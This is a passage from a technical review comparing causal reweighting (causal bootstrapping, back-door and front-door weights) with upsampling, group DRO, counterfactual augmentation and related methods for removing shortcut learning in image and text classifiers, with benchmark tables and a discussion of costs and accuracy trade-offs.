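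Weights alone barely change a network once it classifies every training image correctly, even if it relies on the shortcut. The penalty still applies, because it depends on whether the features reveal the confounder, not on whether the predictions are right. Makar and colleagues also prove, under certain conditions, that if the discrepancy is at most τ, the expected loss under any other link between label and confounder exceeds the loss on balanced data by at most 2τ.

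A network can overfit the penalty too, making the features look independent of the confounder only on the training images. Makar and colleagues therefore choose settings by first rejecting every model whose discrepancy on validation data differs significantly from zero, then picking the most accurate of the rest.

They tested the method on chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection, with the patient's sex as the confounder. They removed women without pneumonia until 90% of the women had it, compared with 10% of the men. Joint balancing then gives the remaining healthy women a weight of 7 and leaves an effective sample size of about 43% of the data. The figures are AUCs, averaged over five runs:

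| Training | Test with the same link | Test without the link |
|---|---|---|
| L2 regularization only | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Weights and L2 regularization | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Weights and independence penalty | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Independence penalty, no weights | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Independence penalty within each label, no weights | 0.73 | 0.71 |

On the test without the link, adding the penalty to the weights improved the result by 0.06, about three times the standard error of the difference. The benefit of the weights is less certain. Adding them to L2 regularization appears to improve the result by 0.07, but the unweighted networks varied so much between runs that this difference is only about one standard error. Those networks also did badly on the test with the link, where the shortcut should have helped them, so some of the runs probably went wrong.

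Weights alone lost 0.17 when the link disappeared and the combination lost 0.10, so both still relied partly on sex. The two penalties without weights lost only 0.05 and 0.02, but they were less accurate to begin with. The theory predicts this for the overall penalty on unbalanced data. The penalty within each label should do better, but Makar and colleagues suggest that it is hard to estimate from small batches, because each batch must be divided by both label and confounder. In the X-ray example, a batch of 32 would contain about one ill patient from hospital B.

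On bird photographs with a 90% link between species and background, the combination again did best, and most of the improvement came from using the weighted penalty during training. The penalty also helped when species and background were unrelated and the weights were about equal, so it helps partly by regularizing training on small datasets. The method was tested with only one confounder, which had two values. With ten hospitals, the penalty would need 45 pairwise comparisons or a different measure of independence.

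## Experiments that compare causal weights with simpler remedies

When the hospital is recorded, back-door weights and simple balancing are meant to produce much the same data set, so there should be little difference between them in experiments. A difference should appear when the hospital is missing but a mediator is available, because balancing by hospital is then impossible. Gowda and colleagues tested both situations with deep neural networks, and theirs is the most direct comparison of causal bootstrapping with upsampling.

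### Five graphs, five image tasks, four methods

Gowda and colleagues' five causal graphs differ mainly in what the analyst has recorded:

- the confounder
- the confounder and a mediator
- one of two confounders, and a mediator
- only a mediator
- the confounder and the level of care (the "biased care" graph)

They tested the methods on artificial data, in which the inputs were points drawn from bell-shaped clusters, and on six image collections, which they combined into five tasks:

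| Task | Confounder | Unseen source |
|---|---|---|
| Gender in CelebA photographs | Rotation by 90 degrees | None |
| Partial lung collapse in NIH X-rays | Rotation by 90 degrees | None |
| Partial lung collapse in X-rays from Boston and Stanford | Hospital | NIH |
| Tumours in tissue images (Camelyon17) | Hospital | A third hospital |
| Above-median wealth in satellite images (PovertyMap) | Malawi and Tanzania, or Kenya and Nigeria | 19 other countries |

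Gowda and colleagues controlled the strength of the shortcut by drawing a fixed share of the positive examples from one source and the same share of the negative examples from the other. The share ranged from 65% to 95%. They also simulated the mediator as a biomarker that was positive in 95% of ill people and 5% of healthy people.

The comparison covered four methods. Two used the confounded data unchanged, with one training on the images alone and the other adding recorded variables such as the hospital code and the biomarker. The remaining two were causal bootstrapping and upsampling within each label.

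### Chest X-rays with a 95% link

The table gives AUCs for the X-rays from Boston and Stanford, with the link between hospital and diagnosis at its strongest:

| On record | Test set | Images only | All variables | Upsampling | Causal bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Unconfounded | 0.581 | 0.593 | 0.743 | 0.730 |
| | Reversed | 0.091 | 0.075 | 0.756 | 0.728 |
| | Unseen hospital | 0.643 | – | 0.746 | 0.740 |
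| Hospital and biomarker | Unconfounded | 0.590 | 0.893 | 0.748 | 0.745 |
| | Reversed | 0.171 | 0.665 | 0.758 | 0.756 |
| | Unseen hospital | 0.654 | – | 0.749 | 0.743 |
| Biomarker only | Unconfounded | 0.590 | 0.893 | – | 0.736 |
| | Reversed | 0.171 | 0.665 | – | 0.739 |
| | Unseen hospital | 0.654 | – | – | 0.740 |
| Hospital and care level | Unconfounded | 0.578 | 0.718 | 0.745 | 0.736 |
| | Reversed | 0.097 | 0.193 | 0.759 | 0.742 |
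| | Unseen hospital | 0.636 | – | 0.746 | 0.740 |

After ordinary training, the network relied mostly on the hospital. A classifier that used only the hospital would have an AUC of 0.05 on the reversed set, and the network's was 0.091. The network had also learned something about the lungs. Its AUCs are close to what it would get if it ranked patients by hospital first and used the lungs only to rank patients within a hospital, where its AUC was 0.66. It would then score 0.58 on the unconfounded set, if both hospitals are equally common there, and 0.07 on the reversed set.

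This also explains why the network did better at the unseen hospital (0.643) than on the unconfounded set (0.581). All the patients at the new hospital have the same hospital marks, so relying on the shortcut cannot make the network misrank them. A test at one new hospital can therefore make a network look less dependent on the shortcut than it is. Both upsampling and causal bootstrapping raised the AUC at the unseen hospital by about 0.10, which suggests that the networks learned more about the lungs.

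Giving a network extra inputs is a poor remedy for the bias. Adding the hospital code alone made little difference. Adding the biomarker as well raised the AUC to 0.893 on the unconfounded set, but the AUC fell to 0.665 when the link was reversed, so the network still used the hospital. A doctor who ignored the X-ray and read only the biomarker would have scored 0.95 on every test set. The network with all the variables has the same scores with and without a recorded hospital because Gowda and colleagues gave it the hospital code in both cases.

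### Upsampling's small lead

Upsampling scored higher than causal bootstrapping in all nine comparisons where both were possible. The differences range from 0.002 to 0.028, and most are no larger than the variation between runs. Gowda and colleagues reasonably describe the two methods as performing similarly.

Upsampling may have its small lead because it keeps more of the different images in the training data. Suppose a class has 1,000 images, 950 of them from the main hospital, and both hospitals are equally common overall. Upsampling keeps all 1,000 and repeats the 50 from the other hospital 19 times each, which gives 1,900 images. Causal bootstrapping draws 1,000 images with replacement, half from each hospital. The 500 draws from the main hospital include only about 390 different images, so the sample contains about 440 different images. An analyst could avoid leaving out most of the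 missing images by drawing a larger sample or by weighting the training loss.

Causal bootstrapping came closest to upsampling when both the hospital and the biomarker were recorded. In that case, its AUC on the reversed set was 0.756, compared with 0.728 for the back-door weights, a gain of more than twice the variation between runs. The gains were smaller on the unconfounded set (0.015) and at the unseen hospital (0.003). The improvement may be because the weights for this graph spread the extra weight over about twice as many images.

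### Unrecorded confounders, harder tasks and new places

When the data recorded the biomarker but not the hospital, upsampling by hospital was impossible. Causal bootstrapping still scored 0.736 on the unconfounded set and 0.739 on the reversed set, about the same as when the data included the hospital. On this task, the front-door weights therefore removed almost all of the shortcut's effect.

Gowda and colleagues tested partly recorded confounding only on artificial data, because they did not want to add a synthetic confounder to the real X-rays. After upsampling by the recorded confounder, performance was more than 24% lower on the unconfounded and reversed sets, while performance with causal bootstrapping remained steady. This happened because the two confounders were independent among examples with the same label. Repeating examples to balance the recorded confounder left the unrecorded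 one as common in each class as before, so the network could still use it as a shortcut.

They also tested whether networks rely on shortcuts more in some tasks than in others. They measured each task's difficulty by the AUC of a network trained and tested on unconfounded data. They then trained other networks on data with a 95% link and measured how much lower their AUC was on the reversed test set than on the unconfounded one. After ordinary training, the loss was larger for harder tasks, but after causal bootstrapping it was about the same at every level of difficulty. The confounder was easy to recognise in every task, so the difference came from how easily the networks could learn the real signal. Balancing therefore helps most when the diagnosis is difficult and the mark identifying the hospital is obvious.

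Gowda and colleagues tested models on unseen hospitals and countries, using real images and recorded confounders throughout. Models trained the ordinary way did worse in the new places as the confounding in the training data grew stronger. Performance held up with both upsampling and causal bootstrapping on X-rays, tissue images and satellite images. These results support balancing the training data, but they give no reason to prefer causal bootstrapping to upsampling.

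### Missing comparisons

According to the abstract, causal bootstrapping "can significantly outperform existing base practices". It outperforms ordinary training, but it outperforms upsampling only when the analyst lacks the hospital codes or has recorded just one of several confounders. In all of those cases, the successful weights relied on simulated mediators designed to satisfy the front-door criterion, a criterion that real biomarkers rarely meet.

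Gowda and colleagues did not compare causal bootstrapping with group DRO or with weighting the loss. Group DRO would not have worked where hospital codes were missing either, but they could have used it where the codes were recorded. Just Train Twice needs no group labels for the training data, so they could have included it even where those codes were missing, provided they had a small validation set with hospital codes.

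Another useful baseline would have balanced the diagnosis against the biomarker and trained a network to recognise the biomarker. This simpler scheme would probably have performed about as well as front-door resampling, since the two are nearly equivalent. It would still have depended on the causal graph, because without the graph the analyst would have no reason to balance the diagnosis against a biomarker.

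Later work has not filled the gap. *Mechanism Learning* compares front-door weights with ordinary training, but not with any group method.

### Eighteen algorithms on text from different sources

Tan and colleagues made a much broader comparison for recorded confounders. Their DeconDTN-Toolkit (2026) contains nineteen algorithms, eighteen of which they ranked. It does not list causal bootstrapping, but it defines upsampling and downsampling as ways to reach the joint-balancing distribution. In these experiments, the labels were equally common and so were the sources, so joint balancing, equal group sizes and back-door weights all have the same target distribution. The upsampling results are therefore also evidence about back-door weights, although the toolkit may draw its samples differently.

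The tests used six text datasets. In three of them, the confounder was the source of the text:

- clinical notes from two institutions, which may mention drug abuse
- hospital notes for predicting death, from emergency admissions and other admissions
- possible hate speech, from a set of generated examples and from a white supremacist forum

In the other three, it was an attribute: the patient's sex, whether a pair of sentences came from fiction, or whether an online comment mentioned Black people.

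Tan and colleagues selected the training examples so that 20% were positive in one source and 80% in the other, the same rates as at the two hospitals in the example of 1,000 X-rays. They then fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, and tested it on data with the two rates swapped. Each algorithm got 16 random combinations of settings on each dataset. They chose the best by worst-group accuracy on validation data and ran it with five random seeds. The table shows average worst-group accuracy in percent on the swapped data:

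| Algorithm | Three source datasets | Three attribute datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Downsampling | 65 | 62 |
| Upsampling | 64 | 56 |
| LISA | 62 | 60 |
| Deep feature reweighting | 60 | 52 |
| Invariant risk minimization | 59 | 42 |
| Just Train Twice | 58 | 38 |
| Ordinary training | 57 | 38 |
| Group DRO | 57 | 38 |
| Ten others | 56–58 | 34–41 |

The four best algorithms all balance the data in some way. Deep feature reweighting retrains the last layer on a balanced subset. LISA blends pairs of examples that share either a label or a source, but not both. Tan and colleagues cite an argument that LISA's benefit may come from the resulting balance and not from the blending. None of the other ten algorithms did much better than ordinary training on average. They include methods that penalise differences between the sources in the network's features or train the network to remove information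 about the source.

Upsampling improved on ordinary training by 4 to 20 points on all six datasets. Downsampling did at least as well as upsampling on every dataset, although at these rates it discards 60% of the training examples. These results fit the explanation that large networks memorise repeated examples but cannot use a shortcut that no longer helps on the data left after downsampling.

### Why group DRO did no better than ordinary training

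Group DRO's poor result may not contradict the image benchmarks, where it was among the best methods, because the groups were defined differently. Sagawa and colleagues define groups by label and attribute together, while the toolkit's version uses the source alone.

A classifier that relies entirely on the source correctly classifies 80% of the examples from each source. Its losses on the two sources are therefore about equal, and group DRO would leave their weights roughly unchanged. With four groups, one for each combination of source and label, its losses would be high on the positive examples from the mostly negative source and the negative examples from the mostly positive one, so group DRO would give those examples more weight. The result is evidence against grouping by source alone, much like Alloula and colleagues' finding about balancing by sex when the pacemaker was the shortcut.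 It provides little evidence about group DRO with the usual groups.

### How performance changes as the shift grows

The toolkit can also vary the link in the test data gradually. It measures the link as the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the two sources' rates of positive examples, so zero means the rates are equal. The training data had a value of −0.6, and the ranking above is for test data with a value of +0.6.

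Tan and colleagues report the full trend for ordinary training only. As the test value rose from −1 to +1, worst-group accuracy fell almost linearly, and a straight line explained 86%, 94% and 97% of its variation in the three source datasets. Runs with similar worst-group accuracy on data like the training data could differ widely in accuracy on the swapped data. Choosing the checkpoint with the best accuracy on the swapped data did not solve the problem, because ordinary training still performed much worse there than on data like the training data.

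The ranking of the algorithms at other values is unknown. At −0.6, where the shortcut still works, ordinary training would have an advantage. Tan and colleagues also trained with the link in only one direction, and they cite earlier work in which results varied with direction.

### Better ranking or just a correction for the source?

Worst-group accuracy can improve in two ways. The network may get better at recognising the label within each source, or it may stop giving one source higher scores than the other. Tan and colleagues also report the area under the precision–recall curve, which measures how well a classifier ranks positive examples above negative ones and is 1 for a perfect ranking. They calculated it for both sources pooled and as an average of the two separate values. These are the results on the swapped data:

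| Training | Source datasets, pooled | Source datasets, separate | Attribute datasets, pooled | Attribute datasets, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Upsampling | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Downsampling | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.69 |

Balancing clearly improved the pooled ranking but barely changed the ranking within each source, so most of the benefit came from removing one source's advantage over the other. In Gowda and colleagues' X-ray experiment, by contrast, balancing also improved the ranking of patients at a single new hospital. The link in their data was stronger, at 95% instead of 80%, so learning about the lungs would have improved predictions less during ordinary training. The tasks and networks also differed, so the stronger link may not fully explain the different results.

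### Back-door adjustment at prediction time

The algorithm that Tan and colleagues left out of the ranking was back-door adjustment. Despite the name, it works differently from back-door weights. The network receives the source as an additional input during training. To classify a new text, it makes one prediction for each possible source and averages them according to how common the sources were in training:

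Σᵤ P(y | x, u) P(u)

This is the back-door formula for P(y | do(x)), the effect of the input on the label. Causal bootstrapping simulates P(x | do(y)), the effect of the label on the input, and changes the training data instead of the predictions.

The two methods can give different answers even when both work as intended. In the X-ray example, a patient with the lung shadow has a 92% probability of illness at hospital A and 43% at hospital B. Averaging these with weights of 80% and 20% gives 82%, whereas a network trained on the back-door resample would give 86%.

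A more serious problem arises when the text itself reveals the source. The network can then infer the source from the text and ignore the additional input. If it does, changing that input does not affect the prediction. Averaging also requires predictions for combinations that never occurred in training, such as a note in one hospital's style with the other hospital's code.

Tan and colleagues left the method out because its developers did not intend it for networks with features that change during training. They do give its worst-group accuracy on five datasets, using default settings:

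| Dataset | Ordinary training (%) | Back-door adjustment (%) | Upsampling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug abuse | 83 | 52 | 87 |
| Hate speech | 51 | 53 | 58 |
| Death in hospital, by sex | 28 | 39 | 46 |
| Sentence pairs | 36 | 33 | 56 |
| Online comments | 51 | 38 | 67 |

Back-door adjustment did worse than upsampling on all five and worse than ordinary training on three. Tuning may explain some of the difference, since the other two methods had their settings chosen by a search. The result isn't evidence against causal bootstrapping, which uses the same causal formula but avoids both problems by never giving the network a code identifying the source.

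### Generating the missing examples

Weights can only change the influence of existing examples. *Counterfactual augmentation* instead adds altered copies, in which the confounder has a different value and everything relevant to the label stays the same. For the X-rays, this would mean altering the images of the 640 ill patients from hospital A to look as if hospital B's equipment had taken them. The network would then train on images of 680 different ill patients with B's marks, whereas back-door resampling repeats the same 40 several times.

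*Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (Feder, Wald and colleagues, 2023) compares data augmentation with joint-balancing weights. Its main example is clinical notes. Hospitals send patients with certain conditions to certain caregivers, so a classifier can learn to recognise a caregiver's writing style instead of the condition. The paper's augmentation method, CATO, estimates how each note would have looked if another caregiver had written it.

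If one caregiver mostly sees patients with high blood pressure and always records it, a language model asked to rewrite notes in that caregiver's style may treat blood pressure readings as part of the style and invent them for other patients. CATO therefore matches patients who have the same label and similar medications and laboratory results. In one version, a language model rewrites a note in the style of matched notes by the other caregiver. The version for clinical notes uses the numerical representations that a language model produces. It starts with an earlier note about the patient and adds the difference between a matched patient's earlier note and the discharge summary that the other caregiver wrote for that matched patient.

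Augmentation thus needs its own causal assumptions. Among matched patients, the choice of caregiver must be unrelated to anything else that affects the note. The method also needs matched patients who have the same label but the other caregiver, so it cannot fill an empty group.

### Sampling error against generation error

Feder and colleagues use bounds on the expected error to explain the advantage of augmentation. With weights, the error from a limited sample grows as the label and confounder become more strongly linked. With equal classes and a 95% link, the effective sample size is 19% of the data, so an analyst would need about five times as many patients to compensate. Accurate augmentation avoids this problem because every example contributes a version for each value of the confounder.

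Generated examples always contain some error, and collecting more data does not necessarily remove it. Causal weighting should therefore work better than augmentation when the sample is large enough, and augmentation should work better when the sample is small and the generated examples are good.

A simulation by Feder and colleagues supports this. Each input had 10 numbers that depended on the label and 300 that depended on a confounder with eight possible values. A perfect alteration would replace the contribution of one confounder value with that of another, and the researchers tested imperfect alterations that went only part of the way. With 600 examples and a strong link between the confounder and the label, augmentation was more accurate than reweighting even when the alterations went only about 20% of the way. As the sample grew, augmentation levelled off while reweighting kept improving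 and eventually overtook the 20% version, the poorest tested. The best result, 84.9% accuracy, came from alterations that went about 30% of the way, with 1,999 examples. A classifier that saw only the 10 relevant numbers reached 93.4%.

### Restaurant reviews and clinical notes

Feder and colleagues also tested CATO on restaurant reviews. A simple word-count classifier had to predict whether the overall rating was at least 3 out of 5. They selected the reviews so that mentioning the food was correlated with the rating (0.72) in training but not in the same way at test time. GPT-4, a large language model, wrote the altered reviews. The table gives accuracy in percent:

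| Training data | Without the added shortcut | With the added shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Original reviews | 85 | 64 |
| Joint-balancing weights | 84 | 68 |
| Rewritten in the style of a random review | 80 | 62 |
| Rewritten in the style of a review with the same ratings | 84 | 70 |
| CATO | 84 | 75 |

Of the 21 points lost to the shortcut, the weights recovered 4 and CATO recovered 11. Random rewriting made performance worse, so extra text alone does not explain CATO's result. However, CATO had 2,537 generated reviews, while the other two kinds of rewriting had about 1,000 each.

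Feder and colleagues also trained models on clinical notes from a Boston hospital and tested them on notes from elsewhere. When the task was to identify medical conditions, CATO raised precision (the share of detections that were correct) by more than 7 points over ordinary training, and recall (the share of cases found) by more than 8. Reweighting and group DRO also helped, but much less.

The gap was smaller in a task of finding personal details left in anonymised notes. The F1 score was 66.9 after ordinary training, 70.0 with weights and 71.9 with CATO, so weighting gave more than half of CATO's improvement without generating any new notes. Naive augmentation scored 66.5 on the outside notes but had the highest score on notes like the training data, so an analyst who tested only on those would be misled.

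### Counterfactual images

The comparisons on images cover balanced retraining and group DRO, but not causal weights. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) gives three reasons to expect problems with methods that upweight small groups. The analyst may not know which images belong to those groups. A few images cannot represent the variety within a group, however much weight they get. Having several shortcuts makes the groups even smaller. All three reasons apply to back-door weights. Front-door weights do not need hospital codes, but they also concentrate the weight on a few images.

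*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* compares five corrections when training data are scarce and the shortcut is very strong. Counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistent. It generates small changes to an image that reverse the classifier's decision. If such a change affects only the shortcut, the correct label stays the same, and adding the changed image to the training data with that label teaches the network that the shortcut is unreliable. This method did better than group DRO and deep feature reweighting, and was the only one of the five that did not need group labels. However, the study applied group DRO to a network that had already learned the shortcut, whereas analysts normally use it from the start.

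*DDB* uses a diffusion model to fill in parts of existing photographs and discards poor results. It too reports higher worst-group accuracy than existing methods. Neither paper tests causal bootstrapping, so how generated images compare with causal weights is still unknown.

The reproducibility study also kept the strong shortcut in the validation data, as would usually happen in practice. So few validation images contradicted the shortcut that choosing a model or its settings became unreliable. The same problem arises with causal weights. In the smallest dataset that Tan and colleagues used, which had 1,697 hospital notes, each of the two groups that contradicted the link had only about 34 notes for validation.

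## What the method costs

Causal reweighting adds little computation to an ordinary training run. Its larger drawbacks are that it needs extra records and an expert's time, and that it loses accuracy wherever the old shortcut still works. Researchers have measured the loss of accuracy in several experiments, but nobody seems to have measured the expert's time.

### Computation

Gowda and colleagues state that debiasing the data first adds no computation to training, but they report no timings. The claim is plausible when the recorded variables have only a few values. The analyst counts the patients in each group, computes the weights and draws a new data set of the same size, so each pass through the data takes as long as before.

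Continuous variables need more work. Little and Badawy's algorithm for a continuous label gives every example a weight for every simulated label, so 1,000 examples need a million weights and 100,000 need ten billion. If the confounder is itself part of the image, as in Puli and colleagues' X-ray experiment, the analyst has to train another network to estimate the weights.

Upsampling enlarges the data set, and Gowda and colleagues warn that the number of samples it needs can be prohibitive. With two hospitals, though, upsampling within each label can at most double the data. With ten it could multiply the data by up to ten. The table compares the methods for the 1,000 X-rays:

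| Method | Images per pass | Training runs | Images that need a hospital code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1,000 | 1 | None |
| Back-door resampling | 1,000 | 1 | All training images |
| Upsampling within each label | 1,600 | 1 | All training images |
| Subsampling to equal groups | 160 | 1 | All training images |
| Group DRO | 1,000 | 1, often longer | All training images |
| Just Train Twice, four copies | 1,000, then 1,600 | 2, the first one short | Validation images |

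The closest available timings come from the *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, which tested neither upsampling nor causal weights. It mostly trained networks on 800 images. Deep feature reweighting, which refits only the last layer, usually finished within a few passes. Group DRO often needed several hundred passes and sometimes more than 1,000, while ordinary training usually converged well before 300. Each pass was only slightly slower than an ordinary one, and no run took more than two hours.

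These figures probably overstate the cost of group DRO. The study's networks already fitted their training data when group DRO began, so their losses were tiny and the networks changed slowly.

Tuning can take more compute than any of these steps. Idrissi and colleagues ran 250 training runs for each method on each dataset, so the difference between one run and two is small by comparison. Back-door weights for discrete variables have no settings to tune, although the training run still does. Having few settings also helps when validation data are scarce. In the reproducibility study, most validation sets had only two images from each rare group, so a long search could easily find settings that got both right by luck. According to the study, group DRO may have given steadier results partly because it had so few settings to tune.

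### Records and expert time

Causal weights require a confounder or mediator value for every training example. Gowda and colleagues call this a one-time cost, because the finished classifier needs only the image. The cost depends heavily on the variable. A hospital code is often already in the patient's file, but a biomarker may require a laboratory test for each patient in the training set.

Someone also has to draw the causal graph and justify each arrow left out. Gowda and colleagues do not estimate how long this takes, and they could not have measured it in their experiments, because they built the data to match graphs they had already chosen.

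### Inferring the missing labels

If nobody recorded the confounder, a network that has learned the shortcut may help recover it. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) maps the regions of each image that influenced the network's prediction, then groups similar maps into clusters. One cluster might contain faces that the network classified by a watermark, and another might contain faces it classified by the mouth. A person inspects the clusters and labels the images accordingly.

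The reproducibility study tried SpRAy on sets of 1,000 images in which the rarest groups had ten images each. It worked well when the confounder was the brightness of a plain background. In photographs of smiling and unsmiling faces, where a bold watermark usually accompanied a smile, SpRAy assigned 30 unsmiling faces to the rare group with a bold watermark, but only six belonged there. It gave no usable labels for gender in the blond-hair task. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so the researchers marked out the clusters by hand, already knowing which confounder to look for.

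The study's error rates let us calculate how well back-door weights would work with these labels. If the labels were correct, weighting would give the two classes equal shares.

| Classes | Confounder value | Share of each class before weighting | Share after weighting with SpRAy's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dim / bright squares | Dark background | 2% / 98% | 50% / 59% |
| Unsmiling / smiling faces | Bold watermark | 2% / 98% | 11% / 72% |
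| Healthy / cancerous tissue | One of two hospitals | 50% / 2% | 40% / 26% |

For the faces, nearly two thirds of the original difference would remain.

Other correction methods also did worse with incorrect labels. One task was to judge the maturity of ovarian follicles, with size as the shortcut. Deep feature reweighting raised average accuracy across the four groups from 72.5% to 82.7% with true labels, but only to 76.1% with SpRAy's. Group DRO reached 79.2% with true labels and 73.5% with SpRAy's. In a few other cases, the inferred labels gave better results than the true ones, which the study attributes to unreliable model selection.

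Counterfactual knowledge distillation does not require confounder labels, but a teacher must judge altered versions of the images. The study generated four altered versions of each original, so 1,000 photographs would require 4,000 judgements. It used a network trained on unbiased data as the teacher instead of a human expert.

Enouen and Galhotra's concept bottleneck method requires fewer judgements. A person reviews the model's concepts, about 10 to 30 in one type of model and 100 to 200 in another, and rejects the irrelevant ones. The model's scores on the rejected concepts then replace the missing confounder labels in permutation weighting. Six people did the reviewing in one experiment and a language model did it in another. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent for the type with fewer concepts:

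| Training | Waterbirds, six people | Waterbirds, language model | CelebA, language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25.8 | 25.8 | 8.7 |
| Concepts removed | 13.9 | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| Removed, then retrained | 33.2 | 38.0 | 22.2 |
| Retrained with weights | 55.6 | 61.9 | 53.3 |
| Retrained with weights and altered images | 51.9 | 58.3 | 51.3 |

The model had relied so heavily on the concepts that removing them left it little information to use. Most of the improvement here came from the weights. The weighted results on Waterbirds had a standard deviation of about 15 points, so the language model's apparent lead over the six people means little. The language model was at least a workable substitute for them. In the other type of model, weights alone did no better on Waterbirds than removing the concepts (74.2% against 74.4%), while the complete procedure reached 79.4%.

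This approach can correct a shortcut only if a reviewer recognises it as irrelevant. A radiologist, for example, might not know that a faint texture comes from one hospital's scanner.

### Accuracy where the shortcut still works

A shortcut carries real information for as long as the link behind it lasts, so a classifier that ignores it usually does worse on data like the original. Suppose that the lung shadow in the X-ray example appears in 80% of ill patients and 27% of healthy ones. These are the accuracies of two simple rules:

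| Rule | Confounded test | Unconfounded test | Reversed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital only | 80% | 61% | 20% |
| Shadow only | 78% | 78% | 75% |

On the confounded data, even a classifier that used both clues could not exceed 80% accuracy. Ignoring the hospital lowers accuracy by two points on that data but raises it by 17 points once the hospital is no longer linked to the label.

The method lowers accuracy on confounded data more when the genuine signal is weak. In Little and Badawy's experiment with Parkinson's voice recordings, resampling lowered accuracy on confounded recordings from 90% to 73% and raised it on unconfounded ones from 57% to 69%.

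A deployer can use these figures to work out a break-even point. If future recordings will either keep the old link or have none, the original classifier has the higher expected accuracy only when the chance of keeping the link is above 41%, because it is 17 points more accurate with the link and 12 points less accurate without it. For Little and Badawy's simulated data, the threshold is 90%, because resampling lowered accuracy by two points with the link and raised it by 18 without it. If the link could also reverse, the case for resampling is stronger.

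The loss is worth accepting if the classifier will be used at other hospitals, or if the mix of patients at the current ones may change. Even if neither is likely, the loss may be worth accepting for the sake of patients such as the 40 ill ones at hospital B. Keeping the shortcut makes sense mainly when the same hospitals will use the classifier, their illness rates are stable, and somebody checks those rates regularly.

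Even then, staff can recover much of the lost accuracy by adjusting the resampled classifier's odds for each hospital afterwards, much as BiasBal does during training. For a patient with the shadow, dividing the odds by the overall odds of 2.125 and multiplying them by the hospital's own odds of illness turns the 86% back into 92% at A and 43% at B. The hospital's illness rate is then a separate number that staff can update when it changes. The adjustment requires the hospital code at prediction time, and it is exact only if the hospital's marks on the image are separate from the signs of disease.

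### How many examples are needed

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (June 2026) shows that a network can do well after training on only 10% of the original examples. The method needs no group labels. It first trains a network briefly and keeps giving more weight to the examples with the lowest loss, so this network mainly learns the shortcut. It then trains a second network and combines its scores with those of the first, which encourages the second network to learn what the first missed.

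Each example's average loss in the first network measures how hard the example is to classify by the shortcut, and its average loss in the second measures how hard it is to classify by its genuine features. The method selects the examples that the shortcut misclassifies, then fills the remaining places from the others. For small selections, it draws these evenly from 50 levels of difficulty. It then trains a model on the selected examples in the ordinary way.

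On Waterbirds, ordinary training with balanced classes had a worst-group accuracy of 81.2% on the full data. These are the results, in percent, for selections of different sizes:

| Share of images kept | Random | Random, balanced by known groups | Memorization-guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 62.2 | 92.7 | 91.9 |
| 20% | 73.4 | 87.5 | 90.6 |
| 40% | 75.5 | 86.6 | 88.6 |
| 80% | 79.4 | 81.5 | 83.7 |

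The mix of groups evidently matters more than the number of images. Ten percent of Waterbirds is 479 images, and the full data contain about 240 that contradict the shortcut, so a 10% selection can be half rare images. Larger selections can only add common images, which make the shortcut useful again. On Waterbirds, an analyst with group labels could do as well as the guided selection by drawing at random from each group. On coloured digits, where the shortcut was much more strongly linked to the label, the guided selection did better than random selection, at 83.4% against 71.7%, although results from the random selections varied widely.

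A team that collected only 479 bird photographs would not get this result, because its set would contain about 24 rare images, as the random selection did. The networks also needed fewer new images because they had already learned general features from ImageNet. Raising worst-group accuracy also lowered average accuracy from 98.0% to 92.8%.

The smaller data set does not save computation either. Scoring the examples takes 1.1 times as much computation as an ordinary training run. The final run makes ten times as many passes over a tenth of the data, so it matches an ordinary run on the full data, and the total is about 2.1 ordinary runs. The smaller set saves computation only if other projects reuse the selected images and train on them for fewer steps.

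Back-door weights depend on the rare examples in the same way, so any further data collection should focus on those examples. If the weights kept the hospitals' present shares, forty more ill patients from hospital B would raise the effective sample size of the ill class from 500 to 667, while forty more from hospital A would raise it to only 515.
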